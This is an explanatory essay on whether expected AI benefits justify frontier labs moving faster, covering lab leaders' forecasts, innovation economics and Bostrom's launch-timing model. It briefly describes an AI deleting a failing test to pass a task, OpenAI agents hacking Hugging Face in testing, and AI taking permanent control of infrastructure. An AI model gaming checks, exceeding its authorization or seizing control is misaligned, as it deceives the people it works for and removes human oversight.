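# Belief in transformative benefits as a reason for AI labs to move faster

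## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Several heads of AI companies have written that advanced AI could cure most diseases and bring widespread prosperity within years of its arrival. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, summarizes an earlier essay of his as suggesting that AI could contribute to enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, among other things (Amodei, 2026). Anyone who accepts such a forecast can reason that if AI will save millions of lives, each month of delay means more deaths, so the people building it should hurry.

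Does believing that the technology will bring transformative benefits give a company a reason to build AI faster than it otherwise would, and does the company act on that reason? These questions are partly factual. Another question is whether the reason is a good one, since many people who expect the benefits also think AI could do enormous harm.

The labs in question are frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general AI models. Their goal goes by several names. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and can act on its own. Others call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task.

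### What a lab decides when it chooses its speed

A lab sets its speed through several decisions, and they can pull in different directions.

A lab's biggest decision is when to start the next large training run and how large to make it. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this later stage is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly. Both stages need computing power, so a lab must also decide how many chips to buy or rent and how to divide them among the next model, smaller experiments, safety tests and paying customers.

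A lab can use a finished model internally before releasing it to the public, including for research on its successor. This can speed up development even if no customer ever uses the model.

The last decision is who works on what. Some technical staff make models more capable, while others work on security or alignment. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) explains that alignment covers both how well a model follows a user's instructions and intentions and how well it adheres to human values. For example, if a programmer asks a model to repair a program that fails a test and the model deletes the test, it is misaligned in a small way, because it has followed the literal request but not the programmer's intention.

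Anthropic changed nearly all of these settings at once in an announcement on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited internal use of one model pending more tests. It had already moved dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time, but "far from all" of it. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders said the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

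So it is hard to judge a lab's speed from any single decision. A company can hold back its largest training run and recover part of the delay through experiments, or keep a model from the public while its own researchers use it every day. How much a delay matters also depends on what it is compared with. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is very short compared with the years a new drug spends in clinical trials.

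Outsiders have only rough measures of how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News also reported. Another measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. Both measures point toward acceleration, but the second does not show that useful ability is growing seven times faster, because the test text came from OpenAI's own code and, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning.

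### Who gains from an invention

An ordinary company hurries when doing so is profitable. An AI lab might have a further reason to hurry, which is easier to see if we distinguish an invention's total value from the part its maker earns.

Suppose a patient would pay up to $100,000 for a cure if there were no other way to get it, and the manufacturer charges $5,000. The patient gains $95,000. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. If the cure costs $1,000 to make, the manufacturer earns $4,000, about 4 percent of the $99,000 in total value created. A manufacturer that cares only about profit would count $4,000 as the benefit of reaching this patient sooner, while one that cares about the patient as much as about itself would count the full $99,000.

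The proportions in that example are plausible. *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?* (Philipson and Jena, 2005) estimates that innovators captured only 5 percent of the social surplus from the HIV/AIDS drugs that came on the market from the late 1980s onward. Reason's *Drug Companies Don't Get Enough Money* gives the dollar amounts behind that share as nearly $1.4 trillion in surplus, $1.33 trillion of which went to consumers, and $74 billion in lifetime sales.

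The share may be even smaller across the whole economy. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarizes work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in American nonfarm business captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation over the whole postwar period. He estimated that they can capture about 7 percent at first, and that this share declines over time.

Innovators keep little of the surplus they create because a firm usually cannot charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, patents expire, rivals copy, and later inventors build on the idea without paying for it. Nordhaus also showed how badly investors can go wrong if they forget this. He considered a case in which productivity growth in the "new economy" of the late 1990s had jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year. If its entrepreneurs could have kept 90 percent of the resulting surplus, their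 companies would have gained about $6 trillion in value, close to what the stock market actually added between 1995 and 2000. That 90 percent looks far too optimistic next to his estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent.

Nordhaus's exact figure of 2.2 percent should be treated with caution. A commentator at Econlib (2004), an economics website, found a low figure unsurprising, since corporate profits are only 10 or 15 percent of GDP and much of that is a return on ordinary plant and equipment. But he could not follow how Nordhaus reached 2.2 percent, and he doubted that the number should be treated as settled. Neither estimate comes from AI, and an AI lab might keep more of the value it creates than a drug company does if it has few rivals, or less if it is in a price war. The evidence supports only the general pattern that the maker of a valuable new product typically gets a small share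 of its value.

Given that pattern, an economist can interpret lab leaders' visions of cures and abundance as a sign that they put a large weight on consumer surplus. They would then value a dollar of benefit to users as much as a good part of a dollar of their own profit. The symbol for this weight in formulas is θ (theta). This is an interpretation, and no lab has published such a weight.

Consumer surplus measures what users gain. If an AI system did terrible damage, people who had never bought anything from the lab would suffer along with its customers, so a weight on consumer surplus alone would leave out most of that harm.

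### Risk, time and whose lives count

The harm that matters most in this debate is catastrophe, which here means AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If criminals used a model to black out a country's power grid for a week, that would be a disaster but not a catastrophe in this sense. It would be a catastrophe if AI systems took control of the grid, the factories and the armies and people could never again switch them off, even if nobody died during the takeover.

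Arguments about delay weigh the risk of catastrophe against ordinary deaths, which occur at a hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance per year (or per month) that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives a death rate of roughly 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. If medicine could hold everyone at 0.07 percent for life, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, since the expected time until an event with a constant hazard is 1 divided by the rate (here, 1/0.0007). Without such medicine, Bostrom assumes the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. Real death rates climb with age, but the simplification of a constant rate keeps the algebra short.

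Bostrom's basic model treats the danger from launching a superintelligent system differently, as a single probability that everyone faces once. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small risk, and these risks add up, while the operation carries a large risk all at once. Comparing a risk per year with a risk per launch requires specifying how many years are at stake.

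The discount rate, the yearly rate at which someone counts later benefits for less than present ones, also matters. At 3 percent, a year of good life a century from now is worth about 5 percent as much as one today; at 1.5 percent, it is worth about 23 percent as much. Bostrom uses the rate to represent only impatience, because he separately models the risk of dying before the benefit arrives.

Discounting greatly shrinks the 1,400-year figure. If m is a constant annual risk of death and ρ (rho) is the discount rate, a person's remaining years have a discounted value of 1/(ρ + m). Without discounting, 1,400 years against 40 is a ratio of 35 to 1. At a 3 percent discount rate, the values are 1/(0.03 + 0.0007), or about 33 years, and 1/(0.03 + 0.025), or about 18, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. A person who discounts at that rate has far less to gain from a successful launch, relative to what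 they would lose from a failed one. Bostrom therefore finds that discounting moves the best launch date later when longer life is the only benefit. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can move the date earlier, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

The remaining choice is about whose interests to include. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose. If a cure comes two years too late for a seventy-year-old woman with a failing heart, this view treats that as a complete loss, which no number of happy descendants in later centuries can make up for. The impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, such as a child who will be born in 2400 only if humanity is still around. On this view, the loss from extinction includes the lives of everyone who might have followed,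 as well as those of the roughly eight billion people alive now.

The two views can lead to very different conclusions about waiting. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays could in theory be best if they lowered the risk of extinction. In his 2026 paper he adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work, so the paper's conclusions about speed do not apply for a reader who cares about future generations for their own sake.

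### The main answers

People who have thought about the question fall into roughly four camps, with some overlap.

- Go fast: Bostrom argues that for people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.
- Pace: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so that labs should slow down enough to build it safely, though he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable".
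- Stop: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.
- Doubt that the benefits are near: new treatments must pass through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, so death rates may fall slowly however clever the AI is, a point Bostrom himself concedes for systems just short of AGI.

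OpenAI's leaders broadly belong with those who want pacing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly to treat disease, but they also ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Doubt about when the benefits will arrive is compatible with either pacing or stopping. It also weakens the case for haste among people who think the risk is small, because finishing a model a year sooner may not bring cures a year sooner.

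## What lab leaders say AI will bring

A call to build AI faster because of its benefits rests on three separate claims: that the benefits will be large, that they are near, and that they are a reason for speed. A lab leader who describes a future without cancer may seem to be making that call, but a person can accept the first two claims and still reject the third. Similarly, people in a town can expect a new bridge to be very useful and to open next spring without wanting the builders to skip the load tests.

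Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all say that AI will bring enormous benefits, and they expect those benefits to have at least begun within about ten years. They agree much less about how fast AI labs should move.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is by far the most detailed of these visions. It covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

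The system he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and direct robots and laboratory equipment. The chips that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

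How much faster would science go with such a country at work? Amodei rejects two extreme answers. One is that the AI would transform the world within days, which he thinks ignores how long it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that extra intelligence would add very little, and he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve sooner. To find the answer in between, he borrows an idea from economics. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes, because the value of one input depends on the supply of the others. He therefore asks about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

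- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose among them.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system, even a huge increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- Human constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
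- Physical laws, such as the limit on how fast anything can travel.

He expects intelligence to get around most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the same limits will make this matter less than people imagine.

He expects the clearest gains in biology. By his account, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons. A tiny number of scientists make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in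 bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and poorly supported, so a lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them all at once.

These reasons are suggestive, but each can be read another way. The same names may recur because a first success brings a scientist a better laboratory and students. An overlooked idea looks obvious after it has worked, and nobody keeps a list of equally promising ideas that failed. Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, presents the tenfold figure as a guess. It also depends on AI doing nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing laboratory robots or human staff. An AI that only analyzed existing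 data would soon be limited by the shortage of good data.

He stops short of predicting a hundredfold speedup because experiments take time to run. Suppose a therapy needs five rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and building on the last. The work takes two and a half years even if the thinking between rounds takes no time. A million extra AI scientists could not shorten it, though they could run a thousand such projects side by side. He is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. That is at least as fast on average, but the longer period leaves time for the experiments to finish.

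Amodei's basic prediction is that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that clinical trials need not prevent this, since they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any effect. As a rule, halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of patients needed. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, in nine months, and he assumes about a year from start to finish for a drug of that quality. His 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts today's typical figure at seven to eight years in both the United States and Europe. The forecast therefore relies on AI producing much better drugs than today's, on regulators changing their methods, or on both.

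Amodei expects a compressed century to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and cures for most genetic disease and most mental illness. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95 percent or more. He also thinks the human lifespan might double to about 150 years, although nobody could be sure of that within the decade.

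He defends several of these predictions by pointing to existing trends, but the trends fit some predictions better than others. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for a few decades. A century at that pace would cut them by 87 percent (0.98^100 is about 0.13), which counts as eliminating most cancer, but a 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, and he treats another doubling as a continuation of that trend. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, while the next one would have to come from slowing aging.

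He is less confident about reducing poverty, because of corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments. He guesses that perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000. If it grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400, close to China's level, in ten. He stresses that the scenario will not happen by default. He sees no strong reason to think AI favors peace or democracy.

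In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) restated his medical forecast in September 2026, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In 2024 he had counted from the arrival of powerful AI, but he now counts from the present and has dropped that condition. The dates have hardly moved, since he wrote in 2024 that on an aggressive timeline everything on his medical list might come true in 7 to 12 years, or 2031 to 2036, the same range as the new forecast. He adds that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

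### Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Altman posted *The Intelligence Age* on his website on September 23, 2024, a few weeks before Amodei's essay. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, quotes the best-known line of Altman's essay: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". Two thousand days after the essay was posted is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) describes the essay as enthusiastic but short on specifics.

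Altman (2025) went further on his blog the next year. In *Three Observations*, dated February 9, he wrote that people can now imagine a world "where we cure all diseases". In *The Gentle Singularity*, dated June 10, he wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected systems that can find new insights to arrive in 2026 and thought robots that can do physical tasks might follow in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expected most of this to come from AI that speeds up research, including research on AI, and imagined a decade of research being done in a year or even a month. Unlike Amodei, he did not estimate how much experiments and trials would slow that research.

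Hassabis has made the boldest claim about disease. Business Today (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked whether AI could end all disease, he said it was within reach: "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." His reasoning starts with the structure of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts. Researchers who know a protein's shape can work out what goes wrong in a disease and design a molecule that binds to the right part of the protein. He told CBS News that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. That estimate covers only design, and a drug must still be tested in people. According to Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, he was still speaking of a decade in June 2026, so his target date is now about a year later. The prediction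 hasn't failed, because he said "maybe" and "or so", but that loose wording also makes it hard to disprove.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg says that superintelligence is "now in sight" and will speed up human progress. He ranks the abundance it may produce below personal empowerment, by which he means an AI that helps each person pursue their own goals, create things and be a better friend. He says that others in the industry, whom he doesn't name, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". He doesn't promise a cure for any particular disease, but he predicts that devices such as glasses, which Meta sells, will become people's main computers.

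### Who treats the benefits as a reason for speed

In *Abundant Intelligence*, posted on September 23, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing capacity (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. He argued that a shortage of capacity would force a choice between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wants to create a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, which he expects to take years.

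He treats the benefits as a reason to build, and in part as a reason to build quickly. If waiting did no harm, people could use the ten gigawatts for cancer first and for tutoring afterwards, so the choice is painful only because somebody has to wait. But he is calling for faster construction of data centers, which would both run existing models and train better ones. Running existing models brings today's benefits to more people, but only training better ones pushes the frontier forward. His post does not separate the two uses or discuss risk.

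In *Three Observations*, Altman makes a more economic version of the argument. He claims that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor, say ten. He also claims that the "socioeconomic value" of those steps grows faster than exponentially, so each step multiplies the value by a larger factor than the last, and eventually a tenfold increase in cost brings much more than a tenfold increase in value. He concludes that there is no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

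However, value to society differs from revenue for OpenAI. A company that kept only a few percent of the value might stop investing much earlier, unless it put a large weight on consumer surplus. Altman's argument doesn't establish that OpenAI does this. *Abundant Intelligence* also calls more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue", and a company that cared only about profit could reach the same decision for that reason.

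Some of Sam Altman's other reasons for building and releasing AI quickly have little to do with cures. In a passage of *The Intelligence Age* quoted by Axios, he warns that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over, and mostly a tool for the rich. In *Three Observations*, he defends launching products "early and often" partly because society and the technology need time to adapt to each other.

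Altman is more careful about superintelligence itself. In *The Gentle Singularity* he suggests solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. By September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, he sounded more cautious still. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) he said he suspected OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

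In his letter for Meta, Zuckerberg calls the rest of this decade the likely "decisive period" for whether superintelligence empowers individuals or replaces large parts of society. This is a reason for urgency, but it concerns control of the technology more than its benefits. A company that believes this has a reason to keep up with its rivals, but that reason would be much weaker if all the companies slowed down together.

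Hassabis, by contrast, has leaned toward caution. In Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, he said he would "advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto. He later told Cleo Abram, who hosts Huge Conversations, that given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, done more work like AlphaFold and maybe cured cancer. This suggests that someone can want cures soon without wanting general-purpose chatbots on the market soon. But he has not always separated the two goals. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing DeepMind's mission as "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else".

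Amodei calls for speed once in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and his reason is geopolitical. He says a coalition of democracies should gain a lead over authoritarian states by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. He never argues in the essay that labs should hurry because people are dying of diseases that AI could cure. In a footnote, he suggests that the pace he forecasts is close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

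When Amodei calls for speed on behalf of patients, he is asking drug regulators to move faster. In his 2026 policy essay, he proposes that agencies prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments and create more flexible routes to approval. These changes would shorten the wait between powerful AI and cures without making powerful AI arrive sooner. For frontier models, he wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. In September 2026, he acknowledged that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", but he called building it too fast reckless and concluded that labs must slow down.

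### What the authors stand to gain

All four men run businesses that benefit when investors, customers and governments believe such forecasts. Axios pointed out that when *The Intelligence Age* appeared, OpenAI was reportedly close to raising about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion. Altman ended *Abundant Intelligence* by promising details of how OpenAI would finance its construction plans. Hassabis runs the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs as well as Google DeepMind. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a Faster, Please! piece by a commentator who favors rapid growth, described Altman as "hardly a disinterested observer".

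When a lab leader has a financial interest in a forecast, it is weaker evidence of what he believes, and weaker still of how much he cares about users, because a leader who cared only about profit would also have reason to publish it. The forecast may still be true. The same goes for a remark Altman made to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick onstage at a G20 summit in 2026. Axios reported that he said OpenAI does not want "to suck up all value" because this would be bad for global stability. Calls for caution are somewhat better evidence, since slowing down can reduce a company's sales, though Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

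In a 2024 essay, Amodei gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. He did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own product. He disliked it when company leaders talked like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought the science-fiction tone of many discussions of the benefits made people take them less seriously. And he wanted to work where he could make the most difference, because he thought market forces would probably deliver the technology and many of its benefits anyway, while the size of the risks depended on what people did. He still wrote the essay because he thought people need hope as well as fear.

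His point about market forces is a reason not to hurry. If most of the benefits will come whatever any single lab does, a lab can do more good by reducing the risks than by trying to bring the benefits forward. But for someone who is already ill, when the benefits come matters as much as whether they come, because a cure that arrives in 2040 won't help a patient who will die in 2035.

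## The case for speed: delay counted in lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" if someone kept that AI from existing. His examples are deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

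In his manifesto, Andreessen cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. His economic argument doesn't require inventors to care about the public. Like Adam Smith's butcher, they can work for money, and the public will still get most of the benefit. But his charge that slowing AI is a form of murder would apply to a lab that slowed down by choice as much as to a government that forced it to.

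This argument counts the lives AI could save but not those it could end. A reply in Fortune (2023) raised this objection and questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Software that prevents car crashes or designs drugs need not be a frontier model, so slowing frontier development would not necessarily delay it. The manifesto also doesn't show how to decide how much danger a given number of saved lives would justify.

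### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's working paper, which was circulating by February 2026, tries to do that calculation. He objects to comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe, while most people will die within decades even if no one builds superintelligence. So he prefers the comparison with heart surgery, which a patient might also put off until a more skillful surgeon is available. That comparison has limits, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent and a failed operation does not prevent future generations from being born.

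His simplest model offers two choices: launch superintelligence now, or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400, unless the launch kills everyone immediately, which happens with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

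The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much life AI would add. Bostrom finds that it would be 33 percent if AI added only 20 years, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

The 97 percent figure is easy to misread because it compares averages, and at high risks nearly all of the average after a launch comes from a small chance of an extremely long life. At a risk of 96 percent, life expectancy would be 56 years after a launch, compared with 40 without one, but 24 out of 25 such launches would kill everyone, a bet few people would accept for themselves.

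The risk x also covers only extinction. If AI took permanent control but left people alive, the launch would be a catastrophe in the sense used so far, but it would not count toward x. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so on his assumptions the tolerable chance of building it could be even higher than 97 percent. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, a possibility that a commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper raised as an objection, giving the example of large numbers of people trapped in servitude.

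### When to launch

In practice, the choice is mostly about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. To find the best time, let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety work reduces P at a steady proportional rate k. If P halves every year, k is about 0.69; if it falls by 10 percent a year, k is about 0.105. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful launch. People alive after a successful launch then live another 1/m1 years on average.

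Now consider waiting a little longer, say a day, which is a fraction dt of a year. This has three effects on the average number of years people can expect:

- People live through the extra day before the launch, which adds dt.
- A share m0 · dt of them die. Each had a chance 1 − P of gaining 1/m1 years, so the loss is m0(1 − P)/m1 · dt.
- The risk falls by kP · dt, which adds kP/m1 · dt.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss, so the best time to stop waiting is when they are equal. Solving for P gives the rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

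P = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0).

Bostrom derives the same rule in more steps in his Appendix A. He writes the total years people can expect as a function of the launch time t, sets the derivative to zero, and finds that the best wait is (1/k) · ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)], where p0 is the starting risk. (He writes r where this derivation has k.) Substituting that wait for t in the risk, p0 · e^(−kt), gives the rule above. If safety never improves, k is zero and the rule gives 1 − m1/m0, or 97 percent, the same cutoff as in the simple model.

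The table below applies the rule to a starting risk of 50 percent, with m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1400. The last column shows the chance that a person alive today survives the wait and benefits from a successful launch. That chance would be 50 percent if the launch happened immediately.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of living to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 50% |
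| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 64% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 88% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 95% |

An early launch is favored when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. When progress is very fast, the work is soon finished and a longer wait would add little. When it is very slow, waiting does more harm than good. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, a ten-year wait would reduce it only from 50 to 45 percent, while 22 percent of people would die before the launch, so a person's chance of benefiting would fall from 50 to 43 percent. The best wait is longest when progress is between these extremes. From a starting risk of 50 percent, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. Below about 2.3 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately.

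The rule treats the speed of safety progress as given, but that speed depends partly on how much money and staff labs devote to safety. A lab that neglected the work would make slow progress, and under the rule it should then launch at a high risk. Speeding up the work would be much better. When risk falls by 10 percent a year, a person's chance of benefiting rises from 50 to 64 percent with the best choice of launch date. If researchers could instead halve the risk every year, the chance would rise to 88 percent.

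### How many deaths a year of delay costs

For a rougher estimate, suppose AI would prevent every death. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 percent of the 8.30 billion people that Statistics Times' *World population* projects for July 2026. For people alive now, a year's delay would then be worth it only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 10 to 9 percent would justify the delay, but a reduction to only 9.5 percent would not.

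The bar is lower when the risk is high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway. At a risk of 50 percent, the bar is about 0.37 percentage points. It also falls by half if AI would prevent only half of all deaths. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, would amount to 7.1 million deaths if it pushed back every cure by the full six weeks. That is equivalent to about 0.09 percentage points of extinction risk.

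Counting lives does not automatically favor speed. Suppose the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year. If it starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting removes five percentage points, far more than is needed to justify the delay. If it starts at 5 percent, the first year removes only half a point, which is too little to justify waiting. Two people who care equally about the dying can therefore disagree about delay because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or how quickly researchers can make it safer.

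The answer also depends on whose deaths are counted. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier timing model, Binder weighed the danger of launching AGI against humanity's other extinction risks and found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational to accept. Binder also noted with concern that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Everyone faces ordinary death as well as extinction, so a person who counts only their own survival has more to lose by waiting than humanity as a whole does.

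The 0.75 percent figure also shows a problem with the death rate in Bostrom's timing model, which sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. With today's population, that would mean about 207 million deaths a year. The model's rate is more than three times the actual 2025 rate, which was 7.67 deaths per thousand people, or 0.77 percent, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*.

The gap arises because most people die old, and much of the world's population is young. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that the crude death rate, the number of deaths per thousand people of all ages, depends on a population's age structure. Assuming a constant death rate can give the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years. This exaggerates the harm of waiting and favors haste.

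When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a more realistic pattern of deaths adds more than five years to the best wait and cuts the acceptable risk nearly in half. A constant death rate of 0.75 percent would raise the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent. But that overstates the change, because that rate would give people 133 more years on average, and in reality their death rate will climb as they age. A compromise is to start at 0.75 percent and let the rate rise by 3.7 percent a year, which keeps the average remaining life at about 40 years. The best wait is then about 15 years, with a risk at launch of about 10 percent.

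Bostrom carries the 2.5 percent rate into most of his more elaborate models, so their results probably lean toward haste as well.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

So far we have assumed that a year of life counts the same whenever it comes. If people discount later years at a rate ρ, the rule becomes (m0 − m1)/(k + m0 + ρ). The larger denominator lowers the acceptable risk, so the launch comes later.

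With no safety progress, a discount rate of 3 percent reduces the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The 97 percent figure therefore holds only for someone who values a year of life in the distant future as much as the next year of life.

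If AI also makes life better, discounting the future can instead make the best date earlier. The table, based on Bostrom's tables and formulas, shows how many years it is best to wait when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Discount rate | Life only longer | Life longer and twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 |

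The reversal doesn't happen in every case. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 22 to 31 years, even if life becomes twice as good.

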